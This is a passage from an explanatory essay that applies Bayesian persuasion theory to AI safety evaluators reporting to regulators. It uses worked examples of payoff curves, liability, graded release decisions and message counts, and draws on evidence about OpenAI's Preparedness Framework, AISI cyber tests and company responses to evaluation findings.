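The evaluator can also find an upper limit on the string's height by laying a ruler across the graph so that no part of the curve is above it. The ruler's height at the prior is an upper limit on the expected payoff from any report, because the ruler is straight and the posteriors average to the prior. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that the lowest such limit equals the best payoff from a report. If a report's expected payoff equals a ruler's height at the prior, both are optimal, and the evaluator doesn't have to check any other report.

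We can read the heights of the ruler's two ends as prices for unsafe and safe models. Dworczak and Kolotilin compare the sender to a manufacturer whose raw materials are the states. Each posterior is a recipe. A belief of 0.75, for example, combines three parts safe models with one part unsafe ones and brings in v(0.75). A wholesaler wants to buy the manufacturer's whole stock as cheaply as possible. The manufacturer will sell only if no recipe would bring in more than selling its ingredients at the wholesaler's prices, which means the ruler must be nowhere below the curve. The optimal report uses only recipes that bring in exactly as much as selling their ingredients would, so its posteriors are beliefs at which the ruler touches the curve.

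For the S-shaped curve, the ruler is the line 1.125μ. A safe model has a price of 1.125 and an unsafe one a price of 0. The gap between ruler and curve is

1.125μ − (3μ² − 2μ³) = 2μ(μ − 0.75)²

which is never negative and is zero only at 0 and 0.75. This one line of algebra proves that no report can pay more than 0.6 × 1.125 = 0.675.

A safe model is worth 1.125, even though the evaluator's payoff never exceeds 1, because adding one to the batch lets a third of an unsafe model pass as well, and 4/3 passes at about 0.844 each come to 1.125. An additional unsafe model would fail, so it is worth nothing. In the benchmark, whose threshold is 0.9, a safe model is worth 10/9. For the cautious evaluator that wants refusals, safe models are worth nothing and an unsafe one is worth 10, because each unsafe model lets it raise the alarm ten times.

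A computer can find the ruler quickly. For a choice between two actions, *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) solves a linear programme with two unknowns, the slope k and the intercept b. Since the payoff curve is straight on both sides of the threshold, the ruler lies on or above the whole curve if it does so at 0, at 1 and on either side of the jump. For the benchmark, the programme minimises 0.6k + b, subject to b ≥ 0, 0.9k + b ≥ 1 and k + b ≥ 1. The solution is k = 10/9 and b = 0, which gives the same two thirds as before.

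### When the graph shows only the average score

The theorem holds for any number of states. With three, the beliefs fill a triangle and the payoff is a surface above it, which can still be drawn. With a hundred possible test scores, there are too many dimensions to draw.

In the mean-only case, where the payoff depends only on the average safety score that a message implies, the evaluator could plot its payoff against the average score and pull the string over that curve instead. The height of this string is only an upper bound on the payoff a report can achieve.

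Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with three states, −1, 0 and 1. The receiver sets an action equal to the expected state, and the sender's payoff is the square of the action. (The paper prints the range of actions as 0 to 1, but it must be −1 to 1 for this example.) The graph of the payoff against the expected state is a U with a height of 1 at both ends, so the string is flat at 1. To get 1 every time, the sender would need every message to put the expected state at −1 or 1, which is impossible if the state is sometimes 0. Because the square is convex, full disclosure is best for the sender. Its expected payoff is the probability that the state is not 0, which is 2/3 if the three states are equally likely.

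The error can be just as large in a release decision. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the regulator approves a model if the evaluator's message implies an average score of at least 80. The prior average is 50, so the string over average scores gives an approval rate of 50/80, or 62.5 percent. To achieve that rate, the evaluator would have to fail the other 37.5 percent of models with a message that implies an average score of 0, but hardly any models score 0. The best it can do is pass every model that scores 60 or more. Those models average 80 and make up 40 percent of the total.

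We can still use the shortcut to check whether any report beats silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some report does if the string over average scores is above the curve at the prior average, and that none does otherwise.

To find the best report, the evaluator needs to know which average scores are possible. These averages come from merging actual scores, so their distribution must be what *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) calls a mean-preserving contraction of the original one, which means it has the same mean but is less spread out. The evaluator can still use prices, but they now form a convex curve over the scores instead of a straight line. If this curve is never below the payoff curve, the payoff from a message is at most the price of its average score. Because the price curve is convex, that price is at most the average price of the scores merged into the message.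 So no report can have an average payoff higher than the average price across all models.

In the release example, let the price be 0 for scores up to 60 and then rise by 0.05 per point, reaching 1 at a score of 80 and 2 at 100. This curve is convex and nowhere below the evaluator's payoff. The average price is 1 for the 40 percent of models that score above 60 and 0 for the rest, which gives 0.4 over all models. Therefore no report can get more than 40 percent of models approved.

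## Where an evaluator's payoff gets its curvature

The shape of an evaluator's payoff curve depends on what the evaluator earns, what it fears and how it expects the regulator to react. The evaluator may do best by revealing everything, nothing or something in between, depending on whether the curve bends up, bends down or jumps.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

People who call an evaluator's payoff nonlinear may mean any of three things, and the concave closure can't handle all of them.

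They may mean that the payoff is nonlinear in the regulator's belief, either because it jumps, as the benchmark's does at 0.9, or because it curves smoothly. Concavification is designed for this case.

Calling a payoff "nonlinear" may mean that it depends on more than the average score. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024) note in *On Monotone Persuasion* that most research has dealt with problems in which a message affects the payoff only through the average state it implies. Economists call these problems "linear" even when the payoff is S-shaped in the average. Suppose one message covers only models that score 80, and another covers equal numbers that score 60 and 100. Both average 80, but a regulator who thinks that models below 70 are dangerous will treat the two messages differently, so the problem isn't linear. With two states, the average always captures the whole belief. If a safe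 model counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, the average is μ, the probability that the model is safe. The benchmark is therefore a "linear" problem, even though its payoff jumps.

Or they may mean that the payoff is nonlinear in the overall pass rate. Suppose an evaluator's clients want passes, but its reputation suffers if it passes everybody. If x is the share of models that the regulator approves, let the evaluator's payoff be 4x(1 − x), which is 0 if the regulator approves all models or none, and 1 if it approves half. No payoff curve can represent this. The curve shows the evaluator's payoff at each belief when it reports nothing, and the regulator then makes the same decision for every model, so the curve would be 0 everywhere. The string over it would also be 0, even though the evaluator can get 1 with a report that leads the regulator to approve half the models.

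The method fails here because Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem covers only payoffs that are averages over messages, Σ τ(m) v(μ(m)), so what the evaluator earns from one message can't depend on how often it sends the others. If only the pass rate matters, the evaluator's problem can be solved without the theorem. With a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9, the evaluator can get any share of models approved up to two thirds, so it chooses the share it prefers, here a half. It could pass five in six safe models and no unsafe ones, or three in four safe models and one in eight unsafe ones. The evaluator earns the same under both rules, but the regulator does better under the first, where a pass means the model is certainly safe. Under the second, a pass means a probability of safety of exactly 0.9, the threshold at which the regulator gains nothing by approving.

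Payoffs of this kind arise only when somebody judges the evaluator on many models at once. An evaluator that considers each model separately and maximises its expected payoff always has a payoff curve.

### With the decision fixed, the payoff is a straight line

Suppose the regulator will take action a whatever the report contains. At a belief of μ, the evaluator expects

μ · v(a, safe) + (1 − μ) · v(a, unsafe)

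This is linear in μ. An evaluator that strongly dislikes unsafe releases has a steeper line than one that is indifferent to them, but both lines are straight.

A payoff curve can therefore bend or jump for only two reasons. Either the regulator's decision changes with its belief, or the evaluator cares about the belief itself, not only about the decision and the truth.

If the evaluator cares only about the regulator's decision, the shape of its payoff curve depends on how the decision responds to the regulator's belief and on how the payoff responds to the decision. Suppose the regulator opens a model to a share of users equal to its belief, μ. If the evaluator gets most of its benefit from the first few users, its payoff might be the square root of the share. The curve is then concave, and the evaluator reveals nothing. If most of the benefit comes from near-universal adoption, the payoff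 might be the square of the share. The curve is then convex, and the evaluator reveals everything. The two relationships can also cancel out: if a cautious regulator opens the model to a share of μ² and the evaluator has the square-root payoff, the curve is a straight line and every report is equally good for the evaluator.

### Block, restrict or release

Regulators rarely have to choose between a ban and an unrestricted release. Suppose a regulator blocks a model if its belief that the model is safe is below 0.5, restricts it to vetted users from 0.5, and releases it to everyone from 0.9. The evaluator earns 0 if the model is blocked, r from a restricted release and 1 from a full release, so its payoff jumps at beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9. On a graph of payoff against belief, a straight line from the origin to the payoff of 1 at 0.9 has a height of 5/9 at 0.5. The evaluator's best report depends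 on whether r is above or below 5/9.

If r is 0.4, the lower step lies under the line and doesn't affect the evaluator's reporting. The evaluator still passes all the safe models and one in six of the unsafe ones, as in the benchmark, and the regulator never uses its middle option.

If r is 0.7, the string runs over the edge of the lower step. At a prior of 0.6, the best report now produces beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose there are 80 models, of which 48 are safe and 32 are unsafe. The better message goes to 18 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, and the other message goes to 30 safe and 30 unsafe. The evaluator earns 0.775, compared with 0.7 from silence and 0.667 from the benchmark rule. The regulator blocks none of the models, including the 32 unsafe ones.

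A middle option also tends to raise the standard for full release, because full release then has to be better than restriction as well as refusal. The regulator in the benchmark gains 1 from a safe release and loses 9 from an unsafe one. If it instead gained half a unit from a restricted release of a safe model and lost half a unit from that of an unsafe one, it would allow restricted release once it believed the model was safe with probability 0.5, but full release only once that probability reached about 0.944.

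With many grades, the steps in the evaluator's payoff become so small that its choice of report hardly affects what it earns. Suppose the regulator opens the model to a share of users equal to its belief rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the evaluator earns in proportion. At a prior of 0.65, the evaluator earns 0.6 by staying silent and 0.65 on average with the best report. If the regulator rounds down to the nearest hundredth instead, no report can raise the evaluator's payoff by as much as 0.01. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of possible actions grows.

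OpenAI uses a graded scheme for its own models. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. An internal committee can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decides.

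GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest danger rating in the company's scheme. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It released the model on 3 September 2026 with the measures listed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), including stricter isolation of the model inside the company and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. An evaluator that assumed a simple choice between release and refusal would have misjudged its own payoff curve, because the rating led to a delay and more safeguards.

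AISI, an outside evaluator, later said its test results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

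The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Network defenders would want to know that attacks had become so much cheaper. But both models were already rated Critical, the top tier in OpenAI's scheme, so the results could not have changed either rating. An evaluator that cares only about the decision has a payoff shaped like a staircase, and it gains nothing from evidence that moves a belief along a single step.

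### A threshold the evaluator has to guess

The benchmark evaluator knows that the regulator will approve at 0.9. A more realistic evaluator has to guess the threshold, and this uncertainty alone turns the jump in its expected payoff into a smooth curve.

Let approval be worth 1, and let the evaluator treat the threshold t as a random number. At a belief of μ, the regulator approves if its threshold is μ or lower. The evaluator's expected payoff is the probability of this, so the payoff curve is the cumulative distribution of the threshold:

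v(μ) = P(t ≤ μ)

The slope of a cumulative distribution is the density. While thresholds are becoming more common as μ rises, the curve gets steeper and is convex. Beyond the most common threshold it flattens and is concave. A density with a single peak therefore gives an S-shaped curve. For the density 6m(1 − m), which peaks at 0.5, the curve is

v(μ) = ∫₀^μ 6m(1 − m) dm = 3μ² − 2μ³

This is the S-shaped curve whose best report, at a prior of 0.6, moves the regulator's belief to either 0 or 0.75.

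An evaluator's payoff can have the same curve even when it knows every reader's threshold, if there are many readers with different thresholds. In an example from Kolotilin and colleagues, a government decides which media outlets to censor, and each citizen supports the government if its expected quality meets that citizen's standard. The government's payoff is the share of citizens who support it, which is again a cumulative distribution. Similarly, if an evaluator publishes a report for regulators in many countries and values their approvals equally, it should report as it would to one regulator with an unknown threshold.

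Under the benchmark's best rule, the regulator gains nothing from the report, because "pass" leaves it indifferent between approving and refusing. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the regulator may gain if it has private information, since the evaluator's uncertainty smooths the payoff curve. Suppose the regulator considers a harmful release and a needless refusal equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5, but the evaluator doesn't know this. Without a report, the regulator approves all 100 models, and 60 good approvals minus 40 bad ones give it a net gain of 20. With a report, the evaluator passes the 60 safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones, which raises the net gain to 40. If the evaluator had known the threshold, it would have reported nothing, because the prior was already high enough for approval. A regulator that faces an approval-seeking evaluator therefore has a reason to keep its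 threshold private.

An evaluator that is even slightly unsure of the regulator's threshold will build in the margin for error that the benchmark rule lacks. Suppose it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95. If it aims for 0.9, half of its passes fail to win approval, and its approval rate falls from two thirds to one third. It does best by aiming for 0.95, which secures approval for 63 percent of models. It must then pass only about 8 percent of unsafe models, rather than one in six.

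The threshold's distribution may also have two peaks. Suppose an election will decide whether the regulator is lenient, with a threshold of 0.3, or strict, with a threshold of 0.9, and both outcomes are equally likely. The evaluator's expected payoff then jumps to half its maximum at a belief of 0.3 and to its maximum at 0.9, just as it would if a restricted release were worth half as much as a full one. At a prior of 0.6, the best report leaves the regulator's belief at either 0.3 or 0.9, so a lenient regulator approves every model and a strict one approves half of them. To keep the regulator's belief after a "fail" from dropping below 0.3, the evaluator has to fail a quarter of the safe models.

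Kolotilin and colleagues find that a government facing a polarised public either censors every outlet or allows a single moderate one. Each outlet reports only whether the government's quality is above some cutoff, so the government chooses between silence and a pass/fail report. Their result excludes randomised reports and reports that use the same message for high and low states but not for those in between.

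### Liability and blame

Evaluators can also lose something when a model they passed causes harm. Whether this makes their payoff nonlinear depends on what they lose.

Return to the benchmark, with a prior of 0.6, a known threshold of 0.9 and a gain of 1 from approval. Now let the evaluator lose L whenever an approved model proves unsafe. At beliefs of 0.9 or more its payoff is

v(μ) = 1 − L(1 − μ)

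This is a straight line because the decision is fixed. The liability lowers the curve at 0.9 to 1 − 0.1L but leaves it at 1 when the regulator is certain that the model is safe. The string from the origin goes either to the edge of the jump or to the far end of the curve, whichever makes it steeper. Its slope is (1 − 0.1L)/0.9 if it goes to the edge and 1 if it goes to the far end, and the two are equal when L = 1.

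The evaluator therefore passes one unsafe model in six when L is below 1, exactly as it would with no liability, but passes none and reveals everything when L is above 1. It gains 1 and loses L on each unsafe model it passes, so it wants to pass either as many as the regulator will tolerate or none. Doubling a fine from 0.4 to 0.8 has no effect on the report, but doubling it again eliminates the false passes. The penalty must be larger if the evaluator doesn't always incur it. If only one unsafe release in twenty leads to harm that is traced back to the test, the penalty has to exceed twenty times the gain from approval.

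Raising L further does not make the report less informative. An evaluator with an L of 100 is far more cautious than the regulator, but it still does best by revealing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe the same in their lobbying example, where a lobbyist whose preferred policy is overly sensitive to the truth commissions a fully revealing study.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the two parties' interests closer together can make the report more or less informative. Liability moves the evaluator's interests towards the regulator's, and the report becomes fully informative. But if the regulator moves towards the evaluator by lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, an evaluator without liability will pass 64 percent of unsafe models instead of 17 percent, because a less informative report is enough to win approval.

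Blame can also depend on the belief itself. People may forgive an evaluator for one failure in a nearly perfect record and condemn one whose passes often go wrong. Suppose the blame for each unsafe release is L(1 − μ), where 1 − μ is the share of unsafe models among those that got the same message. Since the chance of a failure is also 1 − μ, the expected loss is L(1 − μ)². Above the threshold the payoff curve is now

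v(μ) = 1 − L(1 − μ)²

which is concave. The string from the origin touches it where the slope of the curve, 2L(1 − μ), equals the slope of the string, v(μ)/μ. Multiplying out gives L(1 − μ²) = 1, so "pass" has to mean

μ = √(1 − 1/L)

This formula applies when it gives a value above 0.9, which requires L to be above about 5.3. For smaller L, the regulator's threshold is the stricter requirement and the benchmark rule is still best. When L is 10, a model that passes is safe with probability 0.949, and the evaluator passes 8 percent of unsafe models.

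The two kinds of blame lead to very different reports, as these calculations for a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9 illustrate:

| L | Unsafe models passed if each unsafe release costs L | Unsafe models passed if the expected loss is L(1 − μ)² | What "pass" means in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 90% safe |
| 2 | 0% | 16.7% | 90% safe |
| 10 | 0% | 8.1% | 94.9% safe |
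| 100 | 0% | 0.8% | 99.5% safe |

A fixed penalty for each false pass eliminates false passes as soon as it exceeds the evaluator's gain from approval. But a few always remain if the blame for each one shrinks as the evaluator's record improves, because the last few bring almost no blame.

The public might well be harsher instead when the evaluator had sounded confident. If the blame for each failure is Lμ, the expected loss is Lμ(1 − μ) and the curve above the threshold is convex. The evaluator again switches from the benchmark to full disclosure, this time when L reaches 10/9. To predict how a damaged reputation will affect reporting, we therefore need to know which failures people resent most, and there is little evidence on this for AI evaluators.

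Evaluators can also limit their exposure to blame in advance. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a critical forum post, quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The disclaimer is accurate, and it also makes the institute harder to blame for a later disaster, which lowers L in the model.

Publicity is another payoff that depends on what readers believe, whatever the regulator decides. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that when evaluators test how often a model misbehaves, headlines distinguish at most between rates above zero ("could"), above 10 percent ("can") and above 90 percent ("will"). He thinks a rate of 1 percent makes almost as good a headline as one of 50 percent. The payoff curve of an evaluator that depended on attention would jump once the danger rose above zero, then stay nearly flat. Its best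 policy would be never to clear a model completely, since only a clean result would lose it the headline.

### How strongly decisions respond

Most of these sources of curvature depend on someone making a decision in response to the report. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for such responses for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading AI models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

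The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access would have counted, provided the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action.

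These figures probably understate how much companies do, because a developer that fixes a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Undercounting is much less likely for binding government action, which is hard to take in secret. One case in 211 suggests that the authorities' response curve has been almost flat over the range of beliefs these reports produced.

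The curve could still be steep somewhere else. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* criticises evaluators for reversing the burden of proof, so that companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. In the model, this is a regulator with a very low threshold. If it refuses release only when its belief in safety falls below 0.1, a report that lowers the belief from 0.6 to 0.3 is alarming but doesn't change its decision. A researcher who saw only such reports would find a flat response, even though a worse result would trigger a ban. A new law that let the authorities block releases could also add a step to the curve.

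While the curve stays flat, the regulator's decision gives an evaluator no reason to prefer one report to another, so its choice depends on other payoffs, such as fees from developers, headlines and the fear of blame. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, worried that the flatness would perpetuate itself, because each alarming result that doesn't affect a release and isn't followed by a disaster gives officials another reason to ignore the next one. He suggested that evaluations should end in a recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release, so that outsiders could later check whether the alarm had been justified.

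## When two messages are too few

None of the payoff curves so far has needed more than two messages, even those with bends, jumps or several steps. An evaluator never needs more messages than there are states, or more than the regulator has decisions. Most of those curves covered only two states, "safe enough" and "not safe enough", so a third message could not have helped, whatever the curve's shape.

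### Counting messages

The number of possible decisions limits how many messages the evaluator needs, because messages that lead to the same decision can be merged, as in the prosecutor example. Merging does not hurt an evaluator that cares only about the decision and the truth, but it may hurt one whose reputation depends on how confident the regulator was.

The limit set by the number of states holds even then. Suppose there are two states and a report leads to beliefs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Because the middle belief is the average of the outer two, the evaluator could shift a little probability from the middle message equally to the outer two, or do the reverse, and the beliefs would still average to the prior. The payoff changes at a constant rate with the size of the shift, so at least one direction doesn't lower it. The evaluator can keep shifting in that direction until one message has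 a probability of zero.

With three states, beliefs are points in a triangle. Any four such points are redundant in the same way, so the evaluator can always drop one. The general result is Carathéodory's theorem. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) uses it to state the limit that the number of states puts on how many messages are needed, alongside the limit from the number of decisions.

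A binary report can therefore be enough even when the payoff is nonlinear. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, the sender can pay to correct the receiver's bias after each report, which puts kinks in a payoff curve over two states. A small change in the cost of correction can make the best pair of beliefs change abruptly, but the sender still needs only two messages.

Unless some outside rule restricts the report, a third message can help only if there are at least three states and three decisions. An unknown threshold effectively increases the number of decisions. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Strategic Communication* (2018) merges two messages only if a privately informed receiver would respond to both with the same plan, meaning the same action for each thing it might privately know. A regulator that can only approve or refuse, and whose threshold may be lenient or strict,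 has three possible plans: refuse either way, approve only if the threshold is lenient, or approve either way. With many possible thresholds there are many plans, and the number of states may be the only useful limit on how many messages are needed.

### Three scores and three decisions

Suppose the best test gives each model a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the three scores are equally common. The regulator looks only at the average score that a message implies. It blocks a model if that average is below 0.6, restricts it to vetted users if the average is at least 0.6 but below 0.9, and releases it fully if the average is 0.9 or higher. The evaluator earns 0.5 from a restricted release and 1 from a full one. The overall average is 0.5, so without a report the regulator would block every model.

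Suppose there are 300 models, 100 with each score. If models with the same score always get the same message, the evaluator can earn at most 100, or 1/3 per model. It can reach that total by getting the 100 top models released, or by giving the top and middle models a single message, which implies an average score of 0.75 and gets all 200 a restricted release. Reporting every score exactly also earns 100, because the middle models score below the 0.6 needed for restricted release.

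With two messages and randomisation, the evaluator can earn 125, or 5/12 per model, in two ways. It can pass all the top models and 25 of the middle ones, chosen at random. Those 125 models average 0.9, so the regulator releases them. Or it can pass all the top and middle models and 50 of the bottom ones, chosen at random. Those 250 average 0.6, so they get restricted releases, which also earn 125 in total. No two-message report earns more, because one of the messages has to lead to a refusal. If both implied an average of at least 0.6, the overall average would also be at least 0.6, but it is only 0.5.

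With three messages, the evaluator can earn 150, or 1/2 per model:

| Score | Models told "release" | Models told "restrict" | Models told "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average score implied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Evaluator's earnings | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The two-message report that aims for full release fails 75 middle models along with the bottom ones. These middle models score 0.5, so adding only a few top models would lift their average to 0.6. If the evaluator moves 20 top models out of the "release" group, it must also move 5 middle ones to keep that group's average at 0.9. It therefore loses 25 full releases but gains 100 restricted releases, which are worth as much as 50 full releases.

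Prices for the scores prove that no report can do better. Let a score of 0 have a price of 0, a score of 0.5 a price of 1/3 and a score of 1 a price of 7/6, with straight lines in between. The price rises faster above 0.5 than below it, so the curve is convex. It equals the evaluator's payoff at an average of 0.6, where both are 1/2, and at 0.9, where both are 1, and it is never below the payoff. No report can earn more than the average price of all the models, which is

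(0 + 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = 1/2

A fourth message would therefore add nothing. *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (2021) restates a theorem by Piotr Dworczak and Giorgio Martini that every best report in the mean-only case has a price curve like this one, so the method applies beyond these numbers.

An extra top model allows 4/3 more full releases and 1/3 fewer restricted ones, so it adds more than 1 to the total payoff, even though no single release earns more than 1. An extra middle model adds 1/3, even though the regulator would block it based on its own score.

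The same numbers also apply to a regulator that can only approve or refuse, if its threshold is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9 and the evaluator earns 1 from approval.

In this example, the third message helps only if the evaluator randomises. If each score always gets the same message, the payoff is 1/3 per model, however many messages there are. Randomising means that two developers whose models both score 1 can get different messages. If scores were continuous, finer cutoffs could replace some of the randomisation.

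### Rules that add a message

Legal or professional rules can also make an extra message worthwhile. Doval and Skreta (2018) prove in *Constrained Information Design* that with N states and K constraints on averages, such as a cap on the share of false passes, the evaluator never needs more than N + K messages. Only binding constraints count towards K.

The regulator in the earlier example restricts a model when its belief that the model is safe reaches 0.5 and releases it at 0.9, and a restricted release is worth 0.7 to the evaluator. Of the 80 models, 48 were safe, and the best report led the regulator to block none of the 32 unsafe ones. If a law requires at least half of the unsafe models to be blocked, the best report has three messages, even though there are still only two states. The evaluator recommends release for 36 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, restriction for 12 of each, and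 blocking for the other 16 unsafe ones. The evaluator earns 0.71 per model this way, compared with 0.667 from the best two-message report that complies with the law.

Doval and Skreta warn against concluding that two states need only two messages when a penalty replaces the cap. This method subtracts a penalty from the payoff curve for each unsafe model that escapes, then draws the string over the result. At the right penalty, 0.325 in this example, the string touches the adjusted curve at beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The evaluator is indifferent between a report that leads to beliefs of 0 and 0.9, which blocks more unsafe models than the law requires, and one that leads to beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9, which blocks none. To meet the cap exactly, it has to mix the two, which takes three messages. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026), summarising later work by Doval and Skreta, notes that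 the right penalty can depend on the prior. One drawing may therefore not work for every prior.

If the regulator can only approve or refuse, a cap on false passes can't make a third message necessary, because merging two kinds of "pass" into one doesn't change which unsafe models pass. In the benchmark, a cap of one unsafe model in ten would replace the one-in-six rule. A model that passed would then have a 0.9375 probability of being safe, which is more than the regulator needs to approve it.

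Under a minimum standard of informativeness, the evaluator can do better with three messages than with two, because merging messages destroys information. Suppose the benchmark regulator requires the variance of its posterior to be at least 0.2. The evaluator's preferred rule gives 0.18 and full disclosure gives 0.24. Out of 90 models, the evaluator does best by certifying 18 safe ones as certainly safe, giving an ordinary pass to 36 safe and 4 unsafe ones, and failing the rest. Both kinds of pass lead to approval, so the evaluator wins 58 approvals, slightly more than with any two-message report that meets the standard.

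*Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2020) shows that the limit of N + K messages can't be lowered in general. It also proves that constraints every message must satisfy, such as a rule that no message may leave the regulator more than 95 percent sure of safety, never raise this limit.

### Too few messages, bad cutoffs and inconclusive fails

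It is easy to confuse the claim that two messages are too few with two other criticisms of pass/fail reports. One is that a fixed cutoff, which always gives the same message to the same score, does worse than a rule that uses chance. The other is that "fail" shouldn't be conclusive, so that some models get the worst message although the regulator would have made a different decision about them had it known the truth. None of the three claims implies another, as these examples show:

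| Example | Are two messages enough? | Are fixed cutoffs enough? | Is the worst message conclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payoff curve with penalties everywhere except at beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with restriction at 25 and release at 75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three equally common scores, with restriction at 0.6 (worth 0.5) and release at 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
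| Three equally common scores, with restriction at 0.5 (worth 0.4) and release at 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the example with evenly spread scores, the evaluator puts a single cutoff at 50. Models below it average 25, and the regulator gives them a restricted release, although it would have blocked half of them had it known their scores. In the last example, the evaluator reports every score exactly.

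The two examples also have different remedies. If an evaluator replaces "pass" and "fail" with three grades but still assigns them by fixed cutoffs, it gains 0.067 per model in the last example and nothing in the one before it.

### What a missing message costs

Sometimes a law or an industry standard fixes the grades, so the evaluator can't choose the number of messages. Aybas and Turkel adapt the concave closure to this case. With k messages, the evaluator's best payoff is the highest average of k points on the payoff surface, provided the beliefs at those points average to the prior.

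If the evaluator's lowest possible payoff is 0, going from k messages to k + 1 raises its best payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of its current value. The proof takes the best report with k + 1 messages and merges pairs of them. With three messages, there are three possible mergers, and each leaves a different message untouched. The payoffs from the untouched messages add up to the whole three-message payoff, so at least one merger keeps at least a third of it. A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, and a tenth can raise it by at most a quarter.

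In the example with three scores, the third message raises the payoff by only 20 percent, but in other cases a third message can triple it. Suppose every model has exactly one serious weakness. Three kinds of weakness affect 30 percent of models each, and a rare kind affects the remaining 10 percent. Each safeguard works against one kind of weakness, and the regulator will release a model with a safeguard if it is at least 90 percent sure that the safeguard matches the weakness. The evaluator wants as many models released as possible. With three messages, the evaluator names a different common weakness in each and spreads the rare cases evenly among them. Each message is then right 90 percent of the time, and the regulator releases every model. With two messages, the evaluator can make only one persuasive, because any two weaknesses account for at most 60 percent of models and so the two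 messages can't both be right 90 percent of the time if they cover all models. The regulator then releases only a third of the models.

The loss is usually smaller when the messages are brackets on a single scale of scores. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023) study the mean-only case with a limit on the number of messages in *Coarse Information Design*. If the payoff curve is convex or S-shaped, the best report divides the scores into brackets, though other shapes can require a more complicated report. When the curve is convex, the brackets should be narrow where scores are common and where the curve bends most. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the payoff is the square of the average score, the best brackets are equally wide, and N of them capture 1 − 1/N² of the gain from full disclosure. That is 75 percent with two brackets, 89 percent with three and 96 percent with five.

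An evaluator that reports on many models at once may be able to get around the limit on messages. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) studies a channel that has a fixed number of messages and garbles some of them. It shows that a sender with many independent copies of the same problem can do better by choosing the messages for all of them jointly, and it calculates the payoff the sender approaches as the number of copies grows.

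### The case for coarse reports

Even when a third or fourth grade would be useful in theory, there are practical reasons to omit it. Lyu and colleagues point out that people in different parts of an organisation may lack the time or expertise to absorb a detailed report. Aybas and Turkel note that somebody has to define each added grade, standardise it, monitor its use and teach readers what it means. Banks have settled on fairly short scales for grading their loans internally. A 1998 survey that Aybas and Turkel cite found that the fifty largest American banks used between two grades and the low twenties, with a median of five for loans that pass.

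Fewer grades also leave fewer boundaries to dispute. A developer whose model passes comfortably has no higher grade to ask for, while one whose model scores 82 might always press for 83.

But with fewer boundaries, more depends on each of them. Aybas and Turkel describe a study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of 916 collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debt sold in slices of differing risk) issued between 1997 and 2007. A rating agency's own model implied that on average 63.4 percent of each bundle deserved the top rating, AAA, but 75.5 percent received it. Among AAA slices issued before April 2007, only 1.3 percent met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and 92.5 percent met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. This shows that coarse grades are no protection when a lot of money depends on one boundary, though not that a finer scale would have resisted pressure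 better, since investment rules often depended on the rating categories.

The arguments from clarity and cost are stronger, but they mostly concern the summary. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that evaluators working inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every quarter. An evaluator could do that and still put a one-word verdict on the first page. In the theory, though, a regulator that reads the whole document has received full disclosure, so the verdict doesn't change its belief any further. A short summary with a long annex therefore doesn't help an evaluator that wanted a coarse report to hide differences between models.

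### Assurance levels are a different kind of grade

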